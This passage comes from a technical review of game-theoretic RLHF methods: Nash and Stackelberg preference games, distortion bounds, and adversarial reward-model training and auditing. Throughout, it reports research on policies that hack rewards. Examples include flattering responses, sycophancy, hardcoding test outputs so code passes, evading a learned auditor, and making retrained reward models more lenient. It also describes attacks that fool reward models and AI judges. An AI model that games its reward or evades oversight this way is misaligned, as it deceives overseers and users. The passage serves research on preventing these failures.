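Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi(\theta)$ for the reward model that results from retraining on the policy's responses. If $J$ is the policy's score, its full slope has two parts:

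$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \left(\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}.$$

The first part favours responses that score well under the current reward model, and the second reflects how those responses will change that model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026), which also treats the policy as the leader, points out that ordinary repeated RLHF uses only the first part. The policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting data can reinforce the errors. The paper calls this *alignment collapse*.

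Retraining could fail to correct an error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery and the policy learns to flatter in nearly every response. Raters then mostly compare one flattering response with another. The Bradley-Terry model learns only from differences between responses, so the new comparisons contain almost no information about whether flattery is good, and the error persists. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* found that collapse in small neural networks was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true utility.

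The proposed fix is to include the second part of the slope, so that the policy's training accounts for its influence on later reward models. This can help in the cases where ordinary training collapses, but it isn't obviously safe. If the policy's payoff is its score from the retrained reward model, it can gain from responses that make that model more lenient as well as from responses that deserve a higher score. Wang and colleagues' leader doesn't have this incentive, because its payoff is defined as the user's utility. However, their version needs a good estimate of that utility before the game starts, while the policy-led version at least collects new evidence as the policy changes.

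STA-RLHF and the threshold reward both summarise preferences as one number per response. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises this reliance on a single score and proposes a different sequential game between two policies, which allows raters' preferences to be cyclic, as when they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

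## What is gained by making policies compete for raters' preferences?

A reward model gives each response one score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the score with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. Developers can start with a language model that already picks between two answers when asked, then train it on raters' comparisons.

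The preference model sets the payoffs in a preference game between the policy and a rival. The goal of training is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

### A cycle among three answers

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers. Thirty rank them A, B, C from best to worst, 40 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them C, A, B. The other 10 have no consistent ranking because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A then beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time.

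A cycle this strong needs a few inconsistent raters, because a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities. Weaker cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. For example, if three equal groups hold the three rankings above, each majority is two-thirds. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches the real one, which is 60% for B and 45% for A and C. B therefore gets a score about 0.41 higher than the other two.

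| Comparison | Raters | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 40% |
| B over C | 80% | 60% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% |

The fit ranks B first, although most raters prefer A to B. Its ranking again matches the Borda count, which here ranks the answers by their average win rates.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the ranking also depends on which pairs the raters see. The fit puts A first if nobody compares A with C, B first if nobody compares A with B, and C first if nobody compares B with C. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so in principle it avoids this problem. Munos and colleagues accept that with limited data it will still be less accurate on pairs that raters seldom see.

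To find the equilibrium, subtract one half from each win rate. A's margin over B is 0.1, B's over C is 0.3, and C's over A is 0.2. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities with which the policy gives each answer. If no answer has an advantage against this mixture, then

$$0.1b - 0.2c = 0, \qquad 0.3c - 0.1a = 0, \qquad 0.2a - 0.3b = 0.$$

So $b = 2c$ and $a = 3c$, and since the probabilities add up to one, the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The win rates against this mixture confirm it:

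$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac13(0.6) + \tfrac16(0.3) = 0.5\\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.4) + \tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.8) = 0.5\\
\text{C:}\quad & \tfrac12(0.7) + \tfrac13(0.2) + \tfrac16(0.5) = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

Any rival policy gives some mixture of the three answers, so it also wins exactly half the time. But a policy that always gave B would lose 60% of the time to one that always gave A.

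It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles that matter. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* built a preference model by giving one vote each to five reward models, which scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, brevity and simplicity. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences among 20 responses contained at least one cycle. Some of these cycles may be noise, since the reward models were right only 59% to 78% of the time on held-out data. A cycle among poor responses also has no effect on the equilibrium if some other response beats them all.

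The two methods can also disagree when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. The equilibrium policy always gives A, while a Bradley-Terry fit to equally many comparisons of each pair puts B first because its average win rate is 70%. It isn't obvious that A is the better choice.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Munos and colleagues add the usual KL penalty for both players, so the first player's payoff is

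$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

At the equilibrium both players use the same policy $\pi^*$, and for every rival $\pi$,

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi) \geq \tfrac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A rival can therefore win more than half the time only if it is further from the reference model.

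The penalty also makes the equilibrium unique. Without it, if two answers are paraphrases that always tie, the policy can divide their probability between them in any way. With the penalty, each opponent has exactly one best response, which is the formula from the start with the win rate as the reward. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy of one player is a best response to every equilibrium strategy of the other. Two different equilibrium policies would both have to be the single best response to the same opponent, which is impossible. The equilibrium policy is the best response to itself:

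$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi^*)/\beta}.$$

The equilibrium depends on the size of the penalty. If the reference model gives A, B and C equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium probabilities are about 37%, 44% and 20%, so B is again the most common answer. A strong penalty keeps both policies near the even mixture, and B does best against that mixture. A overtakes B only when $\beta$ falls below about 0.055. The experiments in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* used $\beta = 0.001$, which in this example would bring the policy very close to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

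Researchers use the *duality gap* to measure how far a policy is from equilibrium. Cai and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi) - \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi,\pi_2),$$

which is the best payoff a rival can get against $\pi$ minus the worst payoff $\pi$ can get against a rival. It is zero only at the equilibrium. Without a penalty, always giving B has a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the even mixture has a gap of 0.13. For a real language model, nobody can search over every rival. A researcher can train one strong rival and see how often it wins, but if that training goes badly the policy will look safer than it is.

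### Training by self-play

If raters prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that learns the best response to its latest opponent may never settle, because it can keep moving from B to A to C and back to B. Fictitious play, an old remedy, trains each new policy against an equal mixture of all earlier ones. The average of the policies then approaches the equilibrium, but each single policy may still give only one answer and lose badly to some rival.

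Deploying the average policy would mean storing all the past policies and picking one at random for each prompt, which takes a lot of memory with large language models. Averaging the models' weights doesn't solve this, because it doesn't generally average their output probabilities. Researchers therefore want *last-iterate* convergence, in which the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium and the developer can discard the others.

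Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, has this property. It starts with some policy $\pi_0$, usually the reference model, and repeats three steps with a step size $\eta$:

1. Make an opponent by pulling the current policy slightly towards the reference model: $\tilde\pi_t \propto \pi_t^{\,1-\eta\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\eta\beta}$.
2. Find each response's chance of beating this opponent, $P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)$.
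3. Multiply the opponent's probability of each response by $e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$ and rescale the results to sum to one. This gives $\pi_{t+1}$.

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, the first round raises B's share from 33.3% to 35.6% because B does best against an even mixture. C then becomes less common because it usually loses to B. C is the answer that beats A most often, so A becomes more common as C becomes rarer.

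With step sizes that shrink at the right rate, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after $T$ rounds is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after 8,000 rounds. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same guarantee would take 80 million rounds, so the bound is of little use for the small penalties that work well in practice.

A language model has too many possible responses for exact updates, so the practical version samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. The preference model estimates the chance that the policy's response is better, and the update makes that response more likely if this chance, adjusted for the KL penalty, is above one half. The developer can choose how much weight the opponent puts on the reference model. Munos and colleagues tried several weights on summarising online posts, with the language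 model PaLM 2 Large as the judge.

| Weight on reference model in the opponent | Wins against reference model | Wins against RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent, the reference model, gave by far the worst results. Cai and colleagues explain that a policy trained this way has no guarantee of doing well against stronger opponents. But it also beat the reference model less often than the other policies did, even though it was trained only to beat that model. Either its training stopped short of the optimum, or the judge's preferences differed from the preference model's.

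The 59.8% is the best result from several settings. Weights of 0.25 and 0.375 beat RLHF 51.9% and 56.1% of the time, while weights above 0.5 lost to it. Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend to show that either method is superior. The two methods used different learned models of preference, and one may simply have been more accurate.

Later work improves the convergence guarantees. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method called optimistic multiplicative weights reaches the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. After an initial phase, its duality gap shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. Such an equilibrium exists for the three answers here but surely not for a real language model, since gibberish loses to almost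 everything and so gets no probability in equilibrium.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends self-play to diffusion models, which generate images. According to the review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), Nash learning makes fewer assumptions about preferences but poses a harder optimisation problem.

### When one policy sees the other's answer

The two policies in Nash learning answer at the same time. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, a leader answers first, and a follower is given that answer and trained to write one that raters prefer to it. The leader is trained to write answers that compare well with the follower's reply.

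In the three-answer example without a penalty, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader would win 30% of the time with A, 40% with B and 20% with C, so it always gives B. B is also the Bradley-Terry choice here, but the two choices can differ because the leader's depends only on each answer's worst match-up.

The leader has no reason to randomise, because the follower sees the actual answer. The Nash mixture would win only 32% of the time against such a follower. Against a rival that can't see the answer, the mixture wins half the time, while B may win only 40%. A developer who wants consistent answers may prefer the leader's policy, and one worried about a separately trained rival may prefer the Nash policy.

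Moving in sequence also makes the problem easier to solve. The follower faces an ordinary RLHF problem in which the leader's answer is part of the prompt and the chance of beating it is the reward. Once the follower's best reply $\omega^*$ is known, each of the leader's answers has a single score,

$$r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega^*(\cdot \mid y)}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

so the leader faces an ordinary RLHF problem too. With a KL penalty on both policies, the solution is unique. In practice one language model plays both parts, and a prompt to improve the previous answer puts it in the follower's role. The follower's part of the training gets more weight, so that it adapts faster than the leader's.

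The follower can also help a user who keeps asking for another answer. Suppose the three consistent rankings are equally common and the user likes A best. Independent samples from the Nash mixture include A within two tries 56% of the time and within three 70% of the time. The leader and follower produce A within two tries 67% of the time, and always within three, because the follower moves around the cycle. This advantage is partly artificial, since a system that sampled from the Nash mixture but never repeated an answer would do equally well.

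The first experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and the five-vote preference model. The leader tied with Nash-MD, winning 50.3% of comparisons. The follower's revision beat Nash-MD 59.4% of the time and a standard RLHF method 65.6% of the time. The follower had the advantage of a second attempt, but a second attempt alone didn't help the other models. When Nash-MD revised its own answers, the revision won 49.3% of the time. When the Stackelberg follower revised Nash-MD's answers, it won 60.0% of the time, so the gain seems to come from training the model to revise. However, the experiments used the same preference model for training and judging.

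A larger test trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. The table compares its results with those of a DPO model trained from the same starting point. AlpacaEval estimates human preferences with a GPT-4 judge, and one version corrects for that judge's bias toward long answers. IFEval checks whether answers follow instructions that a program can verify.

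| Model | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Stackelberg leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Stackelberg follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The follower has the best corrected win rate and the worst IFEval score. Its longer prompt may be part of the reason for the low score, since the starting model's IFEval score also fell, to 59.9%, when that model played the follower. DPO has a higher uncorrected win rate, but its training data came from stronger models. The test has no Nash baseline, so it can't show whether sequential play beats simultaneous play at this size. The method's convergence proof covers only the average of its policies.

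### How much average satisfaction can training lose?

A policy can win most comparisons and still serve people badly, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one response to the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much worse off this can leave people. In their model, each user assigns every response a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, whose scores are these values times a constant $b$. At $b = 5$, a user who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

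The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average value any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case. With unlimited comparisons, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At $b = 5$ this is 2.53, so users get at least 39% of the best possible average value.

The proof is short. Let $U(\pi)$ be the average value of policy $\pi$ to users. The Bradley-Terry curve is steepest in the middle, with slope 1/4, and flattens towards the ends. Drawing straight lines around it gives, for any two policies,

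$$P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; b\left(\tfrac14\, U(\pi_1) - \ell\, U(\pi_2)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(b) - \frac12}{b}.$$

Let $\pi_1$ be the Nash policy and $\pi_2$ the policy that users would value most. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including $\pi_2$, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore $U(\pi_2)/U(\pi_1) \leq 1/(4\ell)$, which is the bound above.

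Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose a few users value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users slightly prefer every other response to A. The groups can be sized so that A wins exactly half its comparisons. At $b = 5$, A then has 2.5 times the average value of any other response, but the comparisons look like coin flips. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method has a lower worst-case distortion than Nash learning if each user makes only one comparison.

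RLHF does worse in this model. Without a limit on drift from the reference model, its distortion is at least about $b$ for large $b$, twice that of Nash learning, and at most of order $b^2$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $b$. This can happen when raters often see a response that the reference model almost never produces. Fitting the comparisons with this response makes the Bradley-Terry model less accurate on rarer pairs. Because of the limit on drift, the policy must then choose between the two responses in one of those rarer pairs, and it picks the one with a tiny average value.

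This case arises only when raters compare responses very different from those the reference model usually gives. When the compared responses come from the reference model itself, Gölz and colleagues have only the lower bound of about $b$. The exponential gap is therefore a concern for developers who use old or borrowed comparison data, and may not apply to those who collect fresh comparisons of the reference model's responses.

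### Majorities and minorities

Suppose there is a fourth answer, D, outside the cycle, and most raters prefer each of A, B and C to it. The *Smith set* is the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside the group. Here it contains A, B and C. A training method is *Smith consistent* if the policy it produces only gives responses from this set. If one response beats all the others, it is the only member of the Smith set, so a Smith-consistent method must produce a policy that always gives it.

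Nash learning without a KL penalty is Smith consistent if no two responses tie. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine what happens when the payoff is not the true win rate $t$ but some function $\Psi(t)$, such as the output of an imperfect preference model. They prove that if $\Psi$ is continuous at one half, the method is Smith consistent exactly when

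$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12) \quad\text{and}\quad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \text{ for } t < \tfrac12.$$

The preference model can therefore misjudge the size of every majority, as long as it picks the correct winner and gives opposite results when the two responses swap places. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't guarantee this symmetry.

A small bias against the response shown first can make the equilibrium policy choose the worst response. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70% of the time, and each beats D 51% of the time. The preference model scores close contests correctly but underrates the first response in clear ones, recording 70% as 60% and 30% as 20%. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, any of the three then scores (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.43 for the first player, while D scores 0.49. The first player's equilibrium policy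 always gives D, which loses to everything else. A developer can prevent this by showing each pair to the preference model in both orders and averaging the results.

Smith consistency favours majorities, however small. If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives A. Some researchers want the policy to match the population instead, giving A 60% of the time and B 40%, which they call *preference matching*. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth, learnable function of pairwise preferences can guarantee a unique equilibrium that matches such a target exactly, even if the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If no answer beats all the others, a Smith-consistent method mixes several answers, but their shares needn't correspond to how many people like each one. In the three-answer example, A gets half the probability although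 only 30% of raters rank it first.

A developer who wants a policy to give each answer as often as raters prefer it could instead pick a random rater for each decision, or use ordinary RLHF in the special case where $\beta = 1$ and the reference model gives every answer equal probability. Both methods preserve minority views' share, but the resulting policy loses more than half its comparisons against one that always gives the majority's answer.

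### Bad cases that the average hides

A policy that wins 60% of the time on every prompt has the same average win rate as one that wins 75% of the time on four fifths of prompts and always loses on the rest. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) changes the game to give bad cases more weight, replacing the average with a risk measure from finance, such as the average over the worst quarter of cases.

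In the main version of their game, the cases are the opponent's possible responses. All three answers in the earlier example win half the time on average against the mixture of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Over the worst quarter of the opponent's responses, A wins 37% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. A risk-averse player would therefore shift towards B, which never wins less than 40% of the time.

Horwitz and colleagues show that one policy can train against itself, without a separate opponent policy, even when a nonlinear risk measure means the two players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. This works because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the risk measure. They also prove fast convergence to a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough compared with the effect of the risk measure.

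The idea was tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, and a response counted as a win only when it was both preferred and safer. The table shows the average win rate on the worst eighth of prompts for the best-performing risk measure and for the same training method without a risk measure.

| Prompts | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.1% | 37.1% |
| Safety and preference in conflict | 33.8% | 40.3% |
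| Most severe harms | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Less severe harms | 50.8% | 53.6% |

Average preference win rates didn't fall significantly. But the uncertainty on random prompts was about 10 percentage points for each method, and the worst eighth of 100 samples is only about a dozen samples. Some other risk settings did slightly worse than ordinary training on prompts about severe harms. The training also guarded against bad match-ups with an opponent's responses, while the test measured performance on bad prompts, and the theory doesn't explain why guarding against those match-ups should help on those prompts.

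### A rival policy is not a dishonest rater

The opponent in all these games is another policy that proposes responses. It can't change the raters' comparisons, so the guarantees hold only for the preferences they reported.

Careless rating does little harm if it is spread evenly across comparisons. If raters answer half of all comparisons at random, every margin in the three-answer example halves, and the equilibrium without a penalty stays the same. With a penalty, the effect is the same as doubling $\beta$. Uneven carelessness changes the result. If raters answer at random on half of the comparisons between B and C only, that margin falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and A's share falls from 50% to 33%, even though the comparisons involving A are unaffected.

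Nash learning also gives raters a reason to lie. In the example, C's share depends on A's margin over B, since C is useful mainly because it beats A. Suppose 9 of the 30 raters who rank the answers A, B, C claim to prefer B to A. A then beats B only 51% of the time, and the equilibrium gives A, B and C with probabilities of 59%, 39% and 2%. These raters get more of A, their favourite, and almost none of C, the answer they like least. The lie carries some risk, because if 11 of them told it, B would beat both other answers and the policy would always give B.

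Errors in the preference model cause similar problems even when every rater is honest. If the model overrates flattery, the resulting policy may be unbeatable according to the model but still lose when people judge the responses.

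## Does training against an adversary make reward models and policies more robust?

A reward model can predict raters' choices well on average and still fail on the few responses that matter most. Suppose all of the reference model's responses are equally good, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one in a thousand, which it overrates by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best-response formula multiplies the odds of the overrated responses by about 22,000, so they make up 96% of the policy's output.

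Engineers who train robots in simulation have a similar problem, because the robot's policy learns to exploit any mistake in the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose judging a simulator by the policy that exposes its largest error. For a reward model, the corresponding aim is

$$\min_{\hat r}\;\max_{\pi}\;\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]\,\Big|,$$

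where $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. Dann and colleagues prove that finding the worst-case policy amounts to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the adversary's reward is the error it exposes. Their experiments are on control tasks, where a developer can measure the error by trying the policy in the real environment. With language models, measuring the error means asking people, which is slow and expensive, so the methods below use cheaper substitutes for the true reward.

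An adversary can also leave the reward model alone and target the policy, by writing prompts that lead it to give bad answers.

### Pessimism about the reward

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, let the adversary choose the reward. They assume that the developer has a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more. Many different rewards may fit these comparisons almost equally well, and ordinary RLHF uses the best-fitting one even where the evidence for it is weak. In their method, SPAC, a critic instead picks the reward $f$ that minimises

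$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(x,y)] + \lambda\,L(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. The first two terms measure how much better the policy scores than the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the reward must fit the data. The policy tries to make its lead over the reference model as large as possible. This is a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the critic follows.

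For example, suppose the reference model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 49% and C 1%. Raters have compared A and B often enough to fix A's score at 0 and B's at 1. They have hardly seen C, so its score could be 3 or −1. If ordinary training happens to score C at 3, the policy gives C as often as the KL penalty allows. A policy that always gave C would beat the reference model by 2.48 if the score is 3, but fall short of it by 1.48 if the score is −1. The best pessimistic policy gives B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time, and beats the reference model by 0.5 in both cases. It gives C as often as the reference model does, so C's unknown score cancels out of the comparison.

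In each round of SPAC, the critic finds its reward $f_t$, and the policy then multiplies each response's probability by $e^{f_t/\eta}$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Substituting one step into the other removes the separate reward model, as in DPO. With a single round and a very large $\lambda$, SPAC becomes DPO. With $\lambda = 0$, the preference data has no effect and the policy only learns to imitate example responses.

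Ji and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{T}$ with $n$ comparisons and $T$ rounds. The comparisons need to cover only the responses the best policy would give, whereas methods that rely on the best-fitting reward can fail with such limited coverage. But the bound gets worse when the reference model rarely gives those responses. If it gives the best one once in 1,000 samples, the data-dependent part of the bound can be up to about 32 times larger, and offsetting that would take about 1,000 times as many comparisons.

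They tested SPAC on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using 60,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. After three rounds the model averaged 64.5% on six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.0% for DPO and 60.1% for the starting model. None of these benchmarks measures reward hacking directly, so it is unclear how much reward hacking the pessimism prevented. The tested version also differs from the one in the proof. In the theory, $\lambda$ grows with $\sqrt{n}$, but the researchers set it to 1 to keep training stable. The theorem also applies to an average of the policies from all rounds, while the researchers tested individual policies.

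### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

SPAC steers the policy away from responses that raters have hardly seen. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead train an adversary to find bad responses with high scores, and then teach the reward model to reject them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model in place of the true reward. If $R_1$ is the reward model under attack and $R_2$ the other one, the adversary's reward is

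$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) \quad\text{whenever}\quad R_1(x,y) > T(x),$$

where $T(x)$ is the average score of the starting model's own responses. Responses below this threshold earn the adversary less than any response above it.

The weight $\lambda$ has to be well above 1. Suppose a good response scores 5 and 3 on the two reward models, and a bad one scores 1 and −1. The adversary's reward is the first score minus $\lambda$ times the second. At $\lambda = 1$, this is 2 for both responses. At $\lambda = 10$, it is −25 for the good response and 11 for the bad one. In a test on small reward models, setting $\lambda = 1$ cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%.

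The method keeps only responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. It pairs each with an ordinary response and automatically marks the ordinary one as preferred, so nobody has to label the new pairs. It then adds about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

They also attacked three large downloadable reward models, and asked four people and two language models whether the high-scoring response was worse than the ordinary one.

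| Reward model attacked | Success judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long responses with nonsense in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on the others. In the second row, Llama 405B missed most of the failures that people saw. Part of the gap may come from requiring the AI judge to give the same verdict with the responses in both orders, but Bukharin and colleagues think the bad responses may also have fooled the judge.

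Scores for policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In a synthetic test where another reward model stood in for human judgement, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training could run longer without going wrong. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policy worse, probably because the pairs were too similar.

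Adv-RM can find an error only if the second reward model doesn't share it. If both models overrate flattery, a flattering response has a high $R_2$, and the adversary loses reward by producing it. Shared errors seem likely when both models are trained on the same comparisons, as in the synthetic test, where only the order of the data differed. The automatic labels may also be wrong. In about a fifth of the attacks on Nemotron 340B, people did not find the adversarial response worse. If the training pairs were no cleaner, a similar share of the labels used to train the reward model were doubtful.

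### Scaling down suspicious rewards

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train an auditor to recognise responses that exploit it. The auditor is a small neural network that takes as input the reward model's internal activations just before they become a score. It outputs a number $A$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the response is genuinely good.

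Training pits the auditor against a hacker, a copy of the starting policy whose reward is

$$R(x,y) + \lambda_A \log A(x,y),$$

minus the usual KL penalty. With the default $\lambda_A = 0.5$, a response that the auditor rates at 0.9 costs the hacker only 0.05, and one rated at 0.01 costs it 2.3. The auditor learns from preferred responses in the original dataset, which count as genuine, and from the hacker's responses, which count as exploits.

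If either player improves much faster than the other, the slower one stops learning anything useful. So the auditor initially updates once for every five hacker updates, and later only when the hacker is getting past it. A store of old exploits also keeps the auditor from forgetting them, and works much like fictitious play. Skipping the initial period raised the share of gamed coding tasks in the final policy from 18.4% to 25.5%, and shrinking the store from 1,000 exploits to 250 raised it to 25.0%.

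After the game, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a fresh policy on the reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

with $\gamma$ between 2 and 3. In one test, the auditor gave genuine responses an average of 0.82 and exploits an average of 0.19, although the reward model scored both groups almost equally. Suppose an honest answer has a reward of 2 and a flattering one has a reward of 3. With those ratings and $\gamma = 2$, the gated rewards are 1.34 and 0.11, so the honest answer wins.

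The formula works only if rewards are positive. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so subtracting 4 from both rewards in the example should change nothing. But the gated rewards are then −1.34 for the honest answer and −0.04 for the flattering one, so the flattering answer scores higher. A developer has to rescale the rewards to be positive before applying the formula.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Plain PPO is ordinary RLHF.

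| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Auditing | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

The sycophancy figures come from SycophancyEval, a test of whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. For code gaming, GPT-4 judged whether a program solved the problem or only exploited the visible tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs. Beigi and colleagues don't say how they scored helpfulness, so the last column is hard to interpret. If the scoring favours agreeable answers, plain PPO's 79.2 is inflated, and auditing may not have reduced helpfulness.

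An earlier set of results, on Llama-2-7B, includes the model before RLHF, which gamed 4.2% of coding tasks. Plain PPO raised that to 61.3%, and auditing brought it down to 19.6%, preventing about three quarters of the increase. Auditing also raised the share of problems solved on hidden tests from 34.2% to 35.8%, which suggests that the policy shifted partly from gaming to real solutions.

The frozen auditor is a possible weak point. The researchers argue that it can cope because it trained against a hacker rewarded for evading it, while the final policy faces milder pressure to do so. But the gated reward also rises with $A$, so the policy gains whenever it gets past the auditor. In their own comparison, the hacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44 when they trained it on the gated reward instead, which shows that the pressure is weaker but still present.

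The auditor's labels are also crude, because every response from the hacker counts as an exploit, even a good one. The auditor may therefore partly learn to tell the hacker's writing from the dataset's, and it would then penalise the policy for real improvements that don't resemble the dataset. The helpfulness score suggests that this did little harm here, but a harsher setting, with $\lambda_A = 1$, lowered helpfulness to 73.9 and reduced sycophancy by only another 1.5 points.

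### Does the protection carry over to other attacks?

An auditor trained only on sycophancy could also detect padding, but it was poor at detecting gamed code. Given one genuine response and one exploit, it rated the genuine one higher 82% of the time for sycophancy, 77% for padding and 58% for code, where guessing would give 50%. Hacking spread to other tasks more easily than detection did. When a Llama-2 hacker trained only on coding tasks, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%.

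*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied this kind of transfer in reward models and in models that rank search results. Both kinds of model score texts, so an attack's success is clearly defined. In most of the reward-model tests, an attack succeeded if small edits made a rejected response outscore the preferred one. In the sentence-insertion tests, it succeeded if adding an irrelevant sentence to the preferred response raised its score. The table gives success rates against a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

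| Attack | Ordinary training | Trained on gradient-guided swaps | Trained on inserted sentences | Combined training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and moved words | 93.3% | 73.7% | 85.0% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 95.3% | 68.3% | 92.0% | 64.7% |
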